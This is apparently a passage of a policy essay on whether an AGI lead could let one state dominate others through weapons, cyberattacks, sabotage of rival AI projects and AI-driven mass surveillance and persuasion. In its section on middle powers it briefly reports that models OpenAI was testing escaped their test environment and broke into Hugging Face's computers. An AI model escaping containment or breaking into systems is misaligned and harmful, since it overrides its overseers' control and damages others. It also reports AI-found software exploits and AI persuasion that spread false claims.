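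Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years, about the lead that the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the lagging country, because better sensors would find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

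For this to work against a nuclear-armed rival, four things have to be true:

1. AI speeds up weapons research so much that a short lead is worth decades.
2. The leading state can build the new weapons before its rivals respond.
3. The weapons can destroy or block practically all of a rival's nuclear forces.
4. The leading state's government trusts the weapons enough to attack, or its rivals believe that it does.

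The first premise depends on the size of the lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. At ten times the usual rate of progress, that lead would be worth about six years. This would be a serious advantage, but the coalition's lead over Iraq was at least three times as long. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive if AI improved explosively, because the leader might then have superhuman systems while its rival had only roughly human-level ones.

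Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND treat a weapons breakthrough from AGI as a possibility to prepare for, and list it first among five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. In March 2025, Mitre told a US Senate committee that AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage through "a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In his written testimony, he asked what would happen if someone could call up a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. The example is relevant to weapons because programmers can make software weapons without a factory.

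### From a design to a weapon

Most weapons need factories, and the political scientist James Fearon, like CNAS, doubts that a brilliant design is enough. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he adds that organisations would have to settle thousands of small disputes before a new weapon was ready for use. He suspects that the country that best reorganises its arms industry will make the biggest military gains, and that its success in doing so will depend more on its government than on its AI.

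Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI will make weapons much cheaper to produce, and could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s even without better robots. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) bases its argument on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defence can win.

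The accounts Pimpale cites, from two American rocket companies, only partly support a tenfold fall in costs. Research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of the companies' spending, so total costs would fall by that share if AI did all that work for free. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and operating the rockets would also have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects AI to make components cheaper too. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

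His argument requires one side to have much better AI than the other. If China could also build missiles at a tenth of today's price, the cost-exchange ratio would return to its original level. Single-state control therefore matters much more here than for unemployment.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on middle powers, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could remove this capability. They considered three ways an attacker could do so: destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the system that orders their use, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

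Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Pimpale imagines a dense satellite network that would detect submarines so that underwater drones could follow them. But a state can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the great powers could move some of their submarines into large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal.

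From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could track many Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow seas between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, it never tracked them well enough to destroy them all at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these, because intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine. Even a rough location helps, since it reduces the area an attacker has to bomb. A defending country without AGI can still respond by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster.

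### Missile defence and command systems

A missile fired from Russia or China travels at 20 times the speed of sound and takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Interceptors have to distinguish real warheads from decoys, which are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and perhaps the interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

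An attack on nuclear command systems looks more promising for AI, because much of it could be done by hacking. However, the American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Fearon adds that countries can disconnect their most important systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system designed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

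An attacker also couldn't rehearse the attack, because testing its software on a rival's real command system might look like the start of a nuclear war, and it would have no way to practise sinking all of the rival's submarines at once.

### How the odds combine

According to Pimpale, a disarming strike would have to keep the enemy from launching as soon as it detects the attack, and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same time. The table uses invented success rates to illustrate how likely all four tasks are to succeed together.

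| Success rate for each task | All four succeed if the tasks are independent | All four succeed if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% |

The tasks are probably not independent. The same satellites might find both submarines and trucks, and an AI capable of solving one problem would be more likely to solve the others. In that case, the true figure lies between the two columns, and multiplying the probabilities would overstate how safe deterrence is.

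However, each task consists of many smaller ones. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a one in three chance of destroying all 110 (0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33). Even at 99.9 percent each, the chance that at least one escapes is about one in ten.

Missile defence could make up for a few misses. But if a surviving submarine fired 20 missiles and the defence had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all 20 would be only about 12 percent.

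Some strategists think an attacker doesn't need to destroy every enemy weapon. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which means destroying as many as possible because losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Kroenig similarly argues that a state with the larger arsenal can take bigger risks. Most academics reply that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. Both sides could be right, since a partial advantage might make a president bolder in a crisis without making a surprise attack sensible.

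### When countermeasures come too late

Fearon's confidence depends largely on threatened states being able to respond, and they may not have enough time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. If AI produced a new way to find submarines every year or two, no navy could redesign its boats fast enough. Nets and dummy trucks are much quicker to make, so countries with mobile launchers might adapt sooner than Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines.

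Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". A rival would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors, but might not notice a sudden improvement in how American computers analysed existing data. A secret lead in intelligence analysis is therefore more worrying than a visible programme to build missile interceptors.

Even then, the fourth premise would be doubtful. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI's assessment that it had found every target. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to order it. But greater accuracy would not reduce a president's fear that the AI had missed a submarine.

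The leading state might not need to attack if its rival believed that it could. But the rival would have to decide whether the leading state was bluffing, and the leading state could hardly prove it could attack without revealing which submarines it had found. The rival would then move them.

### What nuclear weapons protect

A rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked can refuse demands that threaten its survival, even if it is far weaker in every other way. Fearon compares a war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the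 two countries have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

Nuclear deterrence is weaker for things the rival values less. A state with AGI-designed drones might seize a disputed island, expecting the rival not to risk its cities over the island. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent economic and digital pressure short of an attack, although Winter-Levy notes that such pressure has a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states.

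### Countries without nuclear weapons

Portugal, the Netherlands and Malawi have no nuclear second strike, so the argument that the leading state could threaten them does not need the third premise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others with better drones or cyberweapons without changing the nuclear balance. Fearon agrees that AGI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, though he expects better surveillance and targeting to favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. This would help a country only if it could get such systems from somewhere other than the attacker.

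A country without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's. Portugal, for example, belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to help each other if attacked and whose nuclear force is mostly American. If China led in AGI, this guarantee would still protect Portugal as long as American submarines could hide. But it would be less convincing, because an American president would have to risk American cities to defend Lisbon against a stronger opponent.

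If the United States led, the guarantee would protect Portugal from other states but not from the United States itself. An American attack on Portugal is hard to imagine, but Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection unless it got something in return, and Portugal would find that threat easy to believe. Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons, might offer a partial substitute. Malawi has no such guarantee to lose, but a leading state would have little reason to attack it.

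Allies may also depend on the leading state's companies for information about a war. According to Tech Policy Press's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, the American firm Planet Labs stopped releasing most of its satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. An ally that uses American AI to analyse American images could lose access to both.

### Cyberattacks

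A cyber threat is more believable than a nuclear one because a state can use cyberattacks without going to war and can increase the harm in steps.

Cyberattacks also have disadvantages for a blackmailer. Attackers often hide who they are, but a blackmailer has to identify itself, at least privately, to make a demand. A demonstration attack also helps the target find the flaw and perhaps fix it before the next attack. This would matter less to a state whose AGI could find new flaws faster than the target repaired them.

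AI is already very good at finding software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the AI model Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), the preview version helped find 271 flaws in Firefox. An earlier Claude model had found 22. The severity of the 271 flaws is unknown, so the counts do not show how much more dangerous Mythos was than the earlier model.

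Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe how groups linked to China used Claude in attacks on foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025. It was the first large AI-assisted operation to be publicly reported. Claude is an American model, but American jurisdiction did not prevent groups linked to a rival state from using it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw helps the defender only if somebody fixes it. The software's maker has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and then every customer has to install it. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that researchers and policymakers warned early in the year that AI could find flaws faster than organisations fixed them. The security company Palo Alto Networks said AI had found 75 flaws in the company's products in a month.

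A backlog of unrepaired software flaws can build up quickly. Suppose AI found 100 flaws a month in a country's software and its engineers could repair only 60. After a year, 480 known flaws would remain, and an attacker who found them independently could exploit them.

Better AI could also write fixes for software flaws more quickly, but a hospital would still have to interrupt its work to install them, and some old equipment can't accept new software at all. An attacker needs only one way in, but defenders can examine their own code and fix a flaw permanently, so the balance might move towards defence once organisations had worked through the backlog of unfixed flaws.

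### Sharing or withholding the tools

Whether a non-leading country benefits from AI that finds software flaws depends on which models it can use, when it gets them and how quickly it makes repairs. Suppose the leading state's best model can find 90 serious flaws in the software of a bank in Lisbon. If the bank uses the same model and repairs everything it finds, an attacker with that model has none of those flaws left to exploit. If the bank has only a weaker model, which finds 60 of the 90, the attacker has 30. Access to the better model doesn't help much if repairs are slow, though. If the bank has repaired only half of the 90 flaws, the attacker has 45, more than if the bank had used the weaker model and repaired everything it found.

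For the same reason, Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a security deficit. The deficit may be large, since China's Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in the hacking tests of July 2026. Open-weight models that are good enough for office work may therefore be a poor defence against a state with the best hacking tools.

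A leading state can protect other countries without sharing its model. Project Glasswing gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to Mythos, and their security fixes reach customers everywhere. A Portuguese ministry that uses Windows benefits even if nobody in Portugal may use Mythos. But Microsoft will not fix a program that a local firm wrote for the Portuguese tax office. Portugal also cannot be sure that the leading state has reported every flaw it knows about, since its intelligence agencies could keep some secret for their own use.

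Middle powers have seen that their access to American models is uncertain. In May, a Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos and did not assume it would always get new models early, according to ORF Middle East. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) notes that the June order came ten days after Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risks within months (Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). The American order was then still keeping Anthropic's best models from the four members other than the United States.

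Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. They could divide up the search for flaws in software that American companies ignore, and share the repairs. This cooperation would shorten the backlog but would not replace the best models for finding flaws.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey go further and want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. New techniques let data centres in several countries work on one training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising ones on the largest models. Europe also has only about a tenth of American computing power. Their argument is partly about safety. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A country that only rents AI has no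 say in how its makers train and contain it, and could suffer a serious cyberattack that no government had ordered.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that fears a foreign AGI could try to stop it from being built. Hendrycks, who directs an AI safety organisation, thinks the great powers can already do this to each other, as do his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. In their view, no state can safely try to dominate the world with AI, because its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

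A rival would start by spying on the project and then secretly sabotage it. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily protect its project by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage the project.

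They want governments to make this stand-off safer by agreeing on what each step means, putting large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. Inspections would help a rival tell whether a data centre is being used to build superintelligence or to run chatbots.

Under this scheme, a government would have to decide when a rival's research had become intolerable, which is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. Acting too early would start a conflict over a harmless project, while by acting too late it would allow the dangerous model to be built and the rival could have copies elsewhere. A clear limit would reduce the confusion but would also let the rival work safely just below it. Karl Mueller of RAND describes this general weakness of red lines in Kreps and colleagues.

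Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). AI could help a project protect itself against hackers and spies. If that protection worked, rivals could threaten the project only with missiles, and a peace that depended on threats to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would be very unstable.

The sabotage itself is also hard to deter. Mueller and two colleagues have compared it to chess, in which a losing player may give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A country behind in AI would accept losing its own project if it could destroy the leader's, so the leader would have to threaten something worse than that loss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States deter attacks on its AI, but warns that publicly calling data centres strategic targets could advertise both their value and their weakness.

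Most non-leading countries could not sabotage an AGI project themselves. China might be able to sabotage an American one, but Portugal would have to rely on another state to do so, and Portuguese firms would then lose the American AI they were using. Forethought suggests that allies persuade American companies to build data centres on their territory, but this might also make those allies targets for missile strikes.

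### Kill switches

A kill switch on a data centre would let another country stop a dangerous project without attacking it. For example, several states might each hold part of a code that the chips needed to keep running, and withhold it if the leading state broke an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the related idea of using AI hardware to help guarantee that one state's AI projects do not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or sovereignty.

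The leading state would have to agree to this, and it would have little reason to. Pimpale similarly argues that treaties have worked only when both sides gave something up. The best time for an agreement is therefore before anyone knows who will win.

Deciding who could use the switch would also be difficult. If any one country could shut down the data centre, each could blackmail the leader and everyone who depended on its AI. If all had to agree, the leader or one of its allies could refuse. Hackers might also take control of the switch, and the leader might move its model to chips without one.

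Finally, the hardware would have to detect forbidden uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often practically identical. A system that detects whales in underwater recordings might also detect submarines. A limit on the total amount of computing would be easier to check, but it would restrict medical research as much as weapons research.

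### War before anyone leads

Fear of a foreign AGI could cause a war even if AGI never brought military dominance. States have started preventive wars because they expected a rival to become too strong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

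Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that American AI was about to find all their submarines, Fearon's arguments would restrain them only if they knew of those arguments and accepted them. Chinese leaders might also see no reason to attack because they expected to copy American AI and make better use of it.

A more likely danger is that countries protect their nuclear forces in ways that make accidents more likely. They might drive mobile launchers faster, allow lower-ranking officers to order a launch, or fire as soon as a sensor reports an attack. Horowitz (2026) expects the states least confident in their second strike to be the most likely to let AI speed up military decisions dangerously. A war could begin this way even if no state had AGI, and it would harm countries that had no part in the race.

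Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close the other side is to AGI, so quick and open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments careless. Mueller suggests making an attack less attractive by offering rivals something they would lose by attacking, such as information about the project or a share of the technology, though the leader would then give up part of its monopoly.

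## Surveillance of one country by another

A state with AGI could spy on people in another country without threatening anyone, and those people might never find out. Surveillance from abroad means a government systematically collects and analyses information about people in another country without that country's consent. Ordinary espionage is narrower. A spy who steals the Portuguese finance minister's briefing papers has already picked a target, whereas a government conducting surveillance might record the messages of everyone in Lisbon and decide later whose are interesting.

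Unlike people's own government, a foreign government normally can't arrest the people it watches. But those people can't vote it out of office, and their own courts have little power over it. Companies also collect personal data, mostly to sell advertising or improve their products. This becomes surveillance from abroad when a foreign government buys the data or orders the company to hand it over.

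To harm people in this way, a state has to get data about them, get past any encryption, analyze the data and then use it. AI can help with all four steps, but it helps most with analysis.

### Getting the data

The best evidence of how much one state can collect comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists in 2013. Through a programme called PRISM, the NSA obtained emails, files and chats from nine American internet companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It also copied traffic from the fibre-optic cables that carry most international data. According to The Guardian, an internal NSA tool counted 97 billion records from computer networks worldwide in March 2013. These were mostly details such as who had contacted whom, rather than the messages themselves. The Intercept reported in 2014 that the NSA was also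 recording practically every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keeping the recordings for up to 30 days.

A country can route its cables around a state it distrusts. After Snowden's disclosures, Brazil's government supported a direct cable to Portugal, partly to avoid American spying. The cable, EllaLink, opened in 2021. But a direct cable makes little difference if the people at both ends use Gmail, because Google holds their messages.

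Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American investigators can demand data from American companies even if it is stored in Europe. This includes files that a Portuguese company keeps with an American cloud provider. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent.

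AI assistants give their makers more intimate data than most earlier services. People type a few words into a search engine, but they tell an assistant at length about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an official may paste in a draft policy and ask for its weak points. An assistant that acts for its users may also have access to their email, calendar and files. Encryption does not keep this data from the provider, because the model normally needs the unencrypted text to produce an answer. Deleting a conversation may not erase the provider's copy. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations for several months as possible evidence in a copyright case.

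Chinese assistants raise the same concern. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

A government can also buy data. In 2024 an American data broker gave the German news organisations netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk a free sample of 3.6 billion location records of phones in Germany. Some of the phones had been inside military bases and intelligence agencies' buildings.

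### Getting past encryption

Encryption protects data on its way from one computer to another. Two computers that have never been in contact usually use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. The security of public-key cryptography depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. To break RSA, a widely used method, an eavesdropper would have to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a known, very large number.

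In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had independently discovered that some cryptographic methods used online are weaker than experts had thought. The problem is mathematical, so organisations will probably have to replace the affected methods instead of correcting a programming error. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They have not named the methods or explained how the attacks work.

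Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and expected it to remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for countries worried about foreign intelligence agencies than for people worried about their bank accounts.

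Nobody outside a small group knows how serious the weaknesses are. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the research did not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA used in online finance. But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the matter, advised people to assume that the research concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind. Both could be right, because an attack can weaken a method without making it practical to break. Organisations often have to replace a weakened method before anyone can exploit it.

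The main danger is to messages that somebody has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they become able to. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for deciding whether this matters. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data has to stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how long it will be before somebody can break the old kind. Suppose a Portuguese ministry needs four years to replace its encryption, and a foreign agency will be able to break the old kind in six. Messages about next month's negotiations are safe, because they will be worthless by then. But an official's medical history may be sensitive for 30 years, so it is at risk if somebody records it today.

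The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards chosen by NIST, the American standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. These standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the older methods. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and update their devices will get it automatically. Government systems and old equipment are harder to upgrade. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an American executive order has moved the federal deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for the first half of 2027.

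So encryption can largely be repaired, at least for future messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI had become good at breaking codes at the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old ones. Researchers can test the replacements before everyone relies on them. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its researchers had just used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, but affected no working system.

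The replacements may also have weaknesses. In late November, Anthropic published a separate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, explains that the new attack would need a large quantum computer. Using it against the current standards would also take vastly more computation than attacks that were already infeasible. The result matters because making the standards larger would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack. It recommends continuing the transition but combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems so that owners can replace any one method quickly.

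This episode also suggests how a leading state could temporarily gain the ability to read other countries' messages. The US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did and told Britain's agency about them through classified channels. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was still examining public rumours that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). The United States publicly urged organisations to change their encryption, which will also protect foreigners from the NSA, but a less scrupulous government could have kept the weaknesses secret and used them to read foreign messages. Such a secret would be difficult to keep for long, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months and a Chinese laboratory might do the same.

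### Reading everything

Intelligence agencies have long been able to collect more than they could read. By 1988, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to the Stasi archive, BStU. That was about one full-time employee for every 180 people in a country of fewer than 17 million. The archive's online collection, Stasi-Mediathek, describes how Stasi staff in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at 15 sorting offices, filtering all the country's letters according to specific instructions. They had machines to open and close envelopes, but a person had to read the letters.

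The same limit applied to much richer agencies. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, tapped cables carrying enormous amounts of international traffic. In 2012 it had about 300 analysts examining the results, and the NSA had another 250, according to documents reported by The Guardian. The analysts relied on computers to search for names, numbers and keywords, and could read only a tiny fraction of the messages.

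A language model can read everything a state intercepts. Suppose a state intercepts 20,000 tokens a day for each of 50 million people, or one trillion tokens in total. A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, so each person's share is about 15,000 words, enough for a day's messages and more than an hour of transcribed conversation. Companies have sold access to small models for $0.10 per million tokens since 2025. At that price, reading all the text costs $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year. The table compares this with human readers, assuming they read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day and earn $100 a day.

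| Who reads the trillion tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| 6.25 million people | $625 million |
| A small model at $0.10 per million tokens | $100,000 |
| The small model, with a better one at $5 per million rereading the most interesting 1 percent | $150,000 |
| The better model alone | $5 million |

Even the most expensive of the three AI options would cost less than $2 billion a year, which a large state could afford. The model would also write notes on what it found, but short notes would add little to the cost.

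Phone calls cost more to monitor because software has to transcribe them first. At OpenAI's original list price of $0.006 a minute, transcribing 100 minutes a day for each of 50 million people would cost $30 million a day, 300 times as much as having the small model read the transcripts. An agency that ran an open-weight transcription model on its own chips would pay far less, but it would still have to find enough chips and store the recordings.

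A cheap model would also make many mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of the 50 million people are of interest, and the model identifies 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 4,950 people correctly and about 500,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. If a better model wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, about half of its flags would be right. This gain in accuracy is a strong reason for an agency to want AGI, even though a much weaker system can do the reading.

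Intelligence agencies have already begun to use AI to surveil foreign populations. In 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. They later reported that the unit had stored recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Because Israel controls much of the Palestinian phone network, it has far better access to this population than most states have to a foreign one.

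In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to monitor social media for protests against China in Western countries and report them to the Chinese authorities. It seemed to run on other companies' models. Its developers had a commercial reason to exaggerate what it could do, so the case is better evidence that there is demand for such tools than that they work.

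An agency also needs staff and procedures to act on what it learns. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a fraud-detection system that correctly identified companies that did not exist. The tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the results. A foreign intelligence agency is presumably better organised, but half a million flags a day would overwhelm it too.

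### Blackmailing officials

A government that knows a foreign official's secrets can threaten to reveal them. In 1954 Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He gave them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. In 1957 they tried to blackmail Joseph Alsop, an influential American columnist, in the same way. Alsop refused and told American officials what had happened.

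AI would make it easier to find officials who could be blackmailed, as Vassall was. Soviet agents had to notice one lonely clerk and arrange a party, while a model could search the messages of a whole civil service for evidence of debts, affairs and crimes. A state could also keep files on people who are not yet important. A student's confessions to an AI assistant might become very useful 20 years later, if the student became a minister.

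Large-scale blackmail would be hard to hide, however. If an agency approached ten officials and each had an even chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 1,000. A report would cause a diplomatic scandal for the agency's government and lead the target country to look for other victims. An agency would therefore probably blackmail only a few carefully chosen people, though a few can be enough in a small country.

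Governments can reduce the danger by making it safer to confess. Britain no longer punishes homosexuality, so the secret used to blackmail Vassall would give a blackmailer much less power over a British official today. Convincing fake videos may also weaken blackmail, since an official can claim that a real video is fake. But fakes also let a blackmailer threaten people who have done nothing wrong.

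### Knowing the other side's position

Spying on negotiators is probably more common than blackmail. At a conference in Washington in 1921, Japan demanded a battle fleet 70 percent as large as the American one. American codebreakers learned from Japanese telegrams that Japan's government would accept 60 percent if necessary. The American negotiators held out for 60 percent and got it. Japan made the concession voluntarily, without knowing that the Americans had read its telegrams.

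The same method failed in 2003, when the United States wanted the UN Security Council to support an invasion of Iraq. In a memo leaked by the GCHQ translator Katharine Gun, the NSA asked for British help monitoring the delegations of undecided members, including Angola, Chile and Pakistan. The United States still couldn't win enough votes and withdrew the resolution. Knowing a government's position helps if that government is secretly willing to concede more, as Japan was, but otherwise it may only shorten the negotiations.

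Important people are also careful. According to a 2006 document leaked by Snowden, an official in another American department gave the NSA the phone numbers of 35 world leaders. These numbers had produced little useful intelligence, according to the document, because the leaders did not seem to use them for sensitive conversations. AI could find more in the careless messages of assistants and relatives, but it can't find a decision that people have discussed only in a closed room.

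A large agency may not need AI to read the messages for ordinary negotiations. If 10,000 Portuguese officials, executives and journalists each produced 15,000 words a day, about 1,250 people could read all of them. But that would be a lot of people to assign to Portugal. AI would let an agency watch every country as closely as it now watches its most important targets.

### Targeted persuasion

A state could also use private data to change people's minds. It could send voters messages suited to their fears, or instruct the AI assistant they use to favour a certain view.

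Experiments have produced different results on how much personal data helps AI persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 for a few minutes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time when it was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics. Without those facts, it did not do significantly better than humans. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British people and found that personalisation had only a small effect. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to give many facts and arguments mattered much more, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

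The second experiment was much larger, so it gives stronger reason to doubt that secret files on millions of people would greatly improve propaganda. Neither experiment used intimate data, such as years of private messages, or tested a trusted assistant that repeats the same suggestion for months. A state that controls the assistant can have it repeat a suggestion without knowing anything about the user.

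### Surveillance systems sold to other governments

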